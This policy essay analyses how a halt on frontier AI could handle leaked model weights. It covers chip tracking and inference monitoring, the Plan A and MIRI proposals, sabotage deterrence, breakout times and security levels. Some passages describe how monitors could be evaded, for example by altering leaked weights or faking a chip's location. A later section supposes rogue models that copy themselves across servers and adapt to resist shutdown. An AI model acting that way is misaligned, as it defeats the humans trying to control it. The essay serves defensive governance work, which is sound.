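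Supporters of a partial halt could reduce this risk by promising less. A government might announce a four-month halt to let the leading companies raise their security to SL4, and say at the outset that it will end early if an outside model passes the frontier on agreed private tests. Four months may well be too short, but if the halt ended on schedule with the work unfinished, the government could ask for two more. That would be easier than persuading people to try again after a halt that was supposed to last until AI was safe.

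## Which leaks a wider halt could still contain, and when it is too late

A halt that binds only the leading companies leaves everyone else free to run and improve the models they have. To stop them, governments would have to control their chips, limit AI research and pressure states that refuse to take part. This would be much more intrusive than stopping a few companies' training runs, and some of the necessary technology isn't ready. Whether it could work depends on which model has leaked and who has it.

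### Measures that could reach outside holders

#### Watching what chips run

Once a dangerous model has leaked, inspectors have to monitor inference as well as training. Barnett describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or they could confirm that chips run only models on an approved list. An approved list is stricter but harder to evade. A little extra training changes a leaked model's weights, so an altered copy would escape a search for the original file, but it still wouldn't be on the list.

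Scher and Thiergart considered it promising to lock a model's weights inside a data centre and monitor that site closely, but a leak rules this out. They also liked limiting how fast data can enter and leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other and a connection to the outside that is fast enough to send text but too slow to join a large training run. Operators could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. But the method is designed not to restrict inference, so a leaked model would run as well as any other.

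Catching a leaked model would take something like a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could compare the chip's memory with the work its operator had declared. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips, but they warned that most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about a more recent proposal, says that the monitoring technology it relies on would take one to two years to prepare.

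If governments needed to act sooner, they could require operators to unplug their chips while inspectors from a rival country watched. This would work today, but the public would lose all the useful services those chips provided.

#### Gathering up small clusters

Inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about. Because a dozen H200s can run Kimi K3, governments would have to bring even small clusters into watched sites. Astral Codex Ten describes a plan which estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Large data centres are hard to hide, and sales records from Nvidia and TSMC would lead to most of the rest.

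Even if that optimistic figure is right, the missing 1.5 percent would be about 225,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run roughly 14,000 copies of K3.

New chips could be easier to track. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose requiring a licence for every sale and resale. They also propose chips that report their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres and stop working if they cross a forbidden border or their permit expires. They think a firmware update could add these features to existing designs, though they don't expect perfect security. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious, because someone who extracts a chip's secret key could fake its location. Inspectors and cameras are cruder, but governments could start using them immediately.

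The burden would fall mostly on universities and small companies, which would have to give up their own machines and rent time in large data centres. Barnett wants governments to start limiting direct sales to small buyers now, before there are many more clusters to collect.

#### Restricting research

Limits on research would slow outside holders by cutting off new methods they could apply to leaked weights. Barnett thinks so few people can advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to let inspectors interview them, and states that keep inspectors out of military data centres would probably keep them out of classified laboratories too. Monitoring researchers would also become much less useful once a leaked model could do the research.

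#### Pressure on states

Some countries would probably stay outside a halt at first. If one of them got a realistic chance of overtaking the members, the members might have legal grounds to leave, according to Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties can allow a country to leave an agreement after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw.

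Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before leaving the agreement. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members who saw an outsider start building one could leave in time to stay ahead. But a state that already has a data centre would catch up on the day it stole the members' best model, and the members might not find out for months. A shorter notice period would let them respond sooner, though it would also make the agreement easier to abandon over a false alarm.

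#### Sabotage and the threat of it

Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that a moratorium would last, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and states would suspect each other of continuing in secret. They expect states to restrain each other by threatening sabotage, a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

A state would start by spying on a rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training runs or make its chips fail. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the computers or power supply of the rival's data centre, and eventually bomb the site. The last step would be a wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of this escalation already acts as a deterrent by default, because nobody can defend a large data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles, and burying one would take years.

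Sabotage could stop a state from using stolen weights in a large data centre, but only until it rebuilt, because the weights would survive on a drive somewhere. Rebuilding would take between four months and a year at the speeds Finke cites. A criminal group using two rented servers would have no large data centre to sabotage. Sabotage could also make diffusion worse, since Hendrycks and colleagues list stealing weights among the covert steps a state might take against a rival.

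The threat of sabotage also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models from criminals and terrorists, yet open enough for rival states to see their progress and sabotage it, as Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They rate the risk of war as high if states rely on sabotage and low under an agreed halt. They favour a halt, but their ratings are plausible, since threatening to bomb data centres seems unlikely to carry less risk of war than inspecting them.

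### Plan A and the MIRI approach

The two most detailed plans for a wider halt differ on whether dangerous models should exist at all. One is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in 2026 by AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the scenario: the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, which delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies keep building AI at a controlled pace, at sites both countries inspect, and for years many people have access to AI of roughly human ability. Each government can destroy the other's AI chips if the deal collapses.

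Under Plan A, a thief in 2035 could steal a model that does AI research as well as the best humans. Plan A also calls for more companies in more countries to have frontier AI, so there would be more places to steal it from. MIRI would stop before anyone trained a model that capable, so the worst possible leak would be of a model that already existed when the halt began.

But Plan A would leave a thief much further behind in chips. Plan A describes a covert Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the rest of the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research. The covert project would have about 0.5% as much research compute as everyone else. In a reply to a reader, its authors said that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage in that world, but might gain a real one in a world that had stopped building AI. MIRI's approach is safer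 against dangers that depend on how capable the leaked model is, while Plan A is better against those that depend on how far ahead of everyone else the model's holder could get.

#### The ban on open weights

Plan A bans further advanced open-weight models, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, has written that it "would still work OK without the open-weights ban". He said this in a quick reply to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique of the plan, and didn't explain why the plan would still work.

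His remark is plausible if the main concern is a race to superintelligence. With nearly all chips in inspected sites, someone who downloaded a model would have little hardware to run it on and would find it even harder to improve. The remark is less convincing if the model could help a few people make a biological weapon, since they might need only one copy and a handful of chips that inspectors had missed.

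The scenario reduces this risk by requiring that publicly released models be bad at AI research. If that restriction applied to open weights, it would have to survive further training by anyone who downloaded them, which developers can't currently guarantee.

#### Publishing research while weights stay secret

Plan A would also make all AI research public, which is almost the opposite of MIRI's approach. Plan A predicts that companies would invest less in new methods if competitors could copy them immediately. Progress would then depend more on chips, which governments can count and, if necessary, destroy.

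One reader objected that outsiders could use the published methods to improve existing open-weight models. The objection is serious because Moonshot turned K3 into K3.1 Pro in about three months, apparently without a new base model. According to another reader, one of the plan's authors accepted in a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would have to depend mostly on regulation rather than transparency. That makes the plan more like MIRI's than it first appears, but outside holders would still get whatever research the regulators allow.

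#### Dismantling the chip industry

A stricter proposal from the same discussion would destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the lithography machines those factories need. The reader who suggested it estimated that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years. Plan A replied that this might be as good as its own proposal or better.

Halting AI chip production would limit the use of leaked weights in a way that neither main plan can. The files last indefinitely, but the reader thought that most AI chips break after about five years of use. Without replacements, outside holders would gradually lose the ability to run the weights. A production halt would also be by far the most expensive measure, and it would have to include China, where Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers were testing a prototype of the most advanced type of lithography machine.

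### Objections about surveillance and enforcement

Under Plan A, governments could read what passes through the monitored chips. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that if most business, politics and private life comes to depend on AI, this access would let governments watch almost everything. The plan lets operators run some AI without recording users' requests, but only on up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. At the rate estimated earlier for K3, that many chips could handle roughly 200,000 conversations at once. A further 100 million H100-equivalents could offer weaker privacy guarantees, and up to 100 billion would offer none.

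Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse without the plan, because fewer companies and countries would control frontier AI and the public would know less about how they used it. He was also willing to allow much more private use. But dropping the ban on open weights would do little for privacy unless people also had unmonitored chips to run the models on, and outside holders need those same chips. Any plan that controls leaked models through their hardware faces this conflict between privacy and control.

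MIRI's approach would intrude less on ordinary users, since inspectors would mainly look for training and could leave existing models alone. It would restrict researchers more. If a dangerous model leaked anyway, inspectors would also need to monitor inference, and much of the privacy advantage would disappear.

Enforcement raises the separate problem of how to settle disputes. In Plan A, the American and Chinese leaders settle one over a risky line of research by bargaining, threatening and yelling at each other. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that neither country would put its economy at the other's mercy without better rules for settling disputes. Radar could show whether missiles were coming during the Cold War, but the sign of a dangerous AI project might be a disagreement among experts.

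A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that regulators could keep up. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training method that made its model slightly smarter. By the time an understaffed American agency got an answer from India, companies elsewhere would have copied the method. He guessed that such a system could at most halve the speed of progress.

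*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the plan doesn't propose a global central planner. Regulators would ban only "egregiously dangerous" research, and the public could examine the evidence. Both measures help against abuse of power, but they don't settle what happens when two governments disagree about the same evidence.

The United States and China may find it harder to agree on terms than on inspections. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, terms the US government might never accept. China's government would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. The spread of good Chinese open-weight models may make agreement slightly easier, because the United States has less of a lead to give up.

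### Which cases leave room for a useful halt

The table below covers four kinds of diffusion at three levels of model ability. A model "able to automate research" can do AI research with little human help. A "directly catastrophic" one could cause mass deaths or escape human control just by running. Each entry shows whether a wide halt that tracks chips and limits research would probably delay catastrophe by at least two years.

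| Who has the weights | Below automating research | Able to automate research | Directly catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival state | Yes | Yes, if the state joins or has few chips | Only if the state keeps control of the model and deterrence works |
| A small circle | Yes | Yes, if its members stay short of chips | Only if authorities quickly find every copy |
| The public, but running it takes a costly cluster | Yes | Perhaps, if few chips escape tracking | No |
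| The public, on consumer hardware | Yes | Doubtful | No |

A halt could still help in every case in the first column, because outsiders would need skilled people and many chips to turn the leaked model into something much more dangerous. Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to belong in the third row of that column. People can use it for crime, and a halt wouldn't stop them, but Epoch AI found that open-weight models struggle even with clearly defined research tasks.

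The middle column is the least certain. By the rough estimates given earlier, a rival state with a tenth of the leading developer's compute might need 5 to 15 years for a tenfold speed-up. That leaves time for negotiation even if the rival refuses to join at first, but a state with as many chips as the leader would leave very little. A small group with the weights could run the model and still lack the chips for serious experiments. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop such a group from sharing the weights further, although they could hardly verify that it hadn't already done so.

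Public release of a model that can automate research is worse because thousands of groups could try to improve it and share what they found. If running the model took a costly cluster, inspectors could still reduce the number of groups doing this. If it ran on home computers, any owner could contribute, and a useful discovery by one would help all the others, including whoever had the largest hidden cluster. A shortage of chips for large experiments might hold them back for two years, but a government would be unwise to count on that.

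In the third column, the leaked model can already cause the catastrophe the halt was meant to prevent. A rival state might guard it as carefully as a nuclear weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think that publicly releasing weights capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a superpower, since terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use them. After a public release, a halt could still prevent more dangerous models, but it couldn't contain the one already released.

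A leaked model can also become more dangerous over time. A thief's copy can leak to the public, further training can add abilities, and cheaper hardware can let more people run the model. A government in one of the better cases therefore has limited time to act.

### Whether anyone could see the window closing

Barnett's *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, identifies 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

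| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer reasoning at inference; building a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing such a model; releasing a model that can survive without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training across scattered sites; failed research restrictions; dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
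| Possible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

The five developments in the top row all involve information, which people can copy but can't reliably destroy. Most of the political obstacles are easier to reverse. A frightened government can change its mind about inspections, but by then the weights or methods it wants to control may have spread too widely to contain.

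Barnett puts the danger earlier than the table of cases does. He considers merely building a catastrophically dangerous model almost irreversible, because a developer can't prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. His definition of such a model is broad and includes any that could help build a dangerous successor or that someone could modify to do so.

The difference between building a model and releasing it still seems important. If one company has the only copies, its government can order it to switch the model off. A rival government may doubt that the company complied, which makes a treaty harder to reach, but enforcement becomes much harder only once the weights get out.

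Barnett also argues that governments can't expect to see a clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, or how to test whether it could start a dangerous chain of AI research by itself. He therefore wants governments to act early.

They can't work out from this argument alone how early to act. Someone could have made the same argument when LLaMA leaked in 2023, yet a halt would still have been possible three years later. But Barnett mostly recommends preparations, such as tracking chips and reporting what models can do. These cost far less than a halt, so it makes sense to start them while the danger is still uncertain.

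### Whether each generation has its own window

A more hopeful view is that a leak puts only the leaked model beyond governments' control. Governments may have missed their chance to control K3.1 Pro, but they can still decide whether anyone builds its successors. Past leaks support this view so far. The leaked LLaMA and Mistral models soon became outdated, and neither enabled its holders to overtake the company that made it.

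In a related argument, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones for several years. If the closed models are safe, they could use that lead to warn people about the next open model and help prepare for it. A long halt would stop the leading developers and eventually erase their lead, so the argument supports a controlled slowdown, like the one in Plan A, more than a full stop.

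Breakout time, an idea from nuclear arms control, can help estimate how much one leak affects the next window. For a country, it is the time needed to build a bomb after abandoning its commitments. For AI, it is the time outsiders would need to get from the best leaked model to a dangerous one. If the gap between those models is *D* months of progress at the old frontier pace, and outsiders move at a fraction *s* of that pace, breakout takes *D*/*s* months.

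| Distance to a dangerous model | *s* = 0.25 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 8 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 12 months | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 6 months | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |

Each leak of a better model leaves outsiders with less progress to make on their own. If they advance at a quarter of the old pace, a leak that gives them 12 months of progress at the old pace shortens the longest halt that could succeed by four years. Governments can still call a halt after such a leak, but it achieves less.

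The hopeful view fails once a leaked model can do much of the research itself, because the leak then also raises *s*, the outsiders' pace. If such a model tripled that pace from 0.25 to 0.75, outsiders would cover a 12-month distance in 16 months instead of four years. Stopping the leading companies would then no longer prevent the next generation of models, since holders of the current one could build it. There are successive windows in which a halt can work, but they keep getting shorter, and the leak of a model that can automate research could be the last that leaves any choice.

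### Models that spread by themselves

Barnett also considers models that no person or organisation holds. These could obtain computing power, copy their own weights to new servers and adapt when people tried to shut them down. Some might spread widely and do little harm, but a catastrophically dangerous one would be extraordinarily hard to stop, because governments would have no owner to arrest, pay or threaten.

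Hardware would limit such a model at first. Running one copy of K3 on rented chips costs at least $160,000 a year, so a similar model that spread by itself would have to earn or steal that much for each copy. It would also need clusters with enough memory, which governments could watch. But a model that ran on home computers could hide among hundreds of millions of machines.

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three options that a country could, in principle, try quickly in an emergency and without anyone's agreement. The country could set off nuclear weapons high above the ground to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shut down the global internet, or use specialised AI tools against the rogue system.

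Vox, reporting on this research, explains that an AI could copy itself across many servers, so stopping it might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. Even then, copies would remain on the disconnected machines and could resume when the network came back. An electromagnetic pulse would harm the people it was meant to protect, and Barnett notes that some data centres have shielding against one. Using specialised AI to stop the system would do less damage, but its users would have to trust it to defeat a system they had failed to control.

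Any government would find it hard to choose among these options in a few hours. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such exercises are inexpensive and could save time in a real attack, but they can't create a good option if none exists. By that stage, a halt on training would only stop people from making the situation worse.

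### What has to be in place first

The most urgent preparations are those that take a long time or that governments can't make up for later. Tracking chips comes first on both counts, because each untracked sale adds to the hardware that could run a model leaked in the future. Governments could start with sales licences, inspections and stronger action against smuggling while engineers develop chips that report their location. Governments would also need to keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, which Barnett considers much easier than finding chips already sold.

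Governments also need to know what developers have built, including models they haven't released. Barnett suggests mandatory reports on incidents and on what models can do, protection for whistleblowers, and perhaps permanent inspectors like those the United States places at nuclear power plants. Without these reports, a government might not learn that a model could automate research until someone had published or stolen the model.

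The next measure is a limit on releasing weights. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist. The table of cases suggests a similar limit for models that can automate AI research. Blocking download sites would not be enough. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) points out that China bans Hugging Face, yet Chinese companies' models account for 41 percent of the site's downloads. The limit has to bind developers in both the United States and China, which makes it a natural subject for early talks between the two countries.

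Tools for monitoring inference can come slightly later, because a halt on training doesn't need them while every leaked model is below the dangerous levels. But the tools still need one to two years of development, so governments would have to pay for that work well before they expected to use them.

#### Security before automated research

A developer should have SL5 security, the level meant to withstand the most capable states, before it has a model that can automate AI research. If a weaker model is stolen, its developer loses some months of lead, but a state that stole a model able to automate research could gain the means to build every later generation itself, and better security afterwards would not undo that. The state might also guard its copy badly, so a theft by one government could become a leak to everyone.

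Hendrycks and colleagues think it is implausible to secure models against superpowers. They think it could take years of extreme effort and would mean moving staff to an isolated site. Many researchers could fail to get security clearances, and Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. If rivals could no longer see what was happening inside the site, they might assume the worst and attack. Hendrycks and colleagues would protect models from terrorists and hostile insiders, and accept that other superpowers will have capable AI too.

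The risk of attack is a good reason to introduce inspections along with SL5. Inspectors don't need to receive the weights to check how many chips a site has or whether it is running a forbidden training job. Scher and Thiergart describe protected hardware that would let two countries run tests both had approved, without either seeing the other's secrets. However, they doubt that current chips are secure enough against a determined state.

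The cost and delay are harder to avoid. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or below SL3, while AI is quickly taking over more of Anthropic's research and development. If SL5 takes three years and automated research arrives in one, a developer would have to halt for two years or accept a serious risk that a rival state gets the model. Even someone who rejects a long halt therefore has a reason to support a two-year one.
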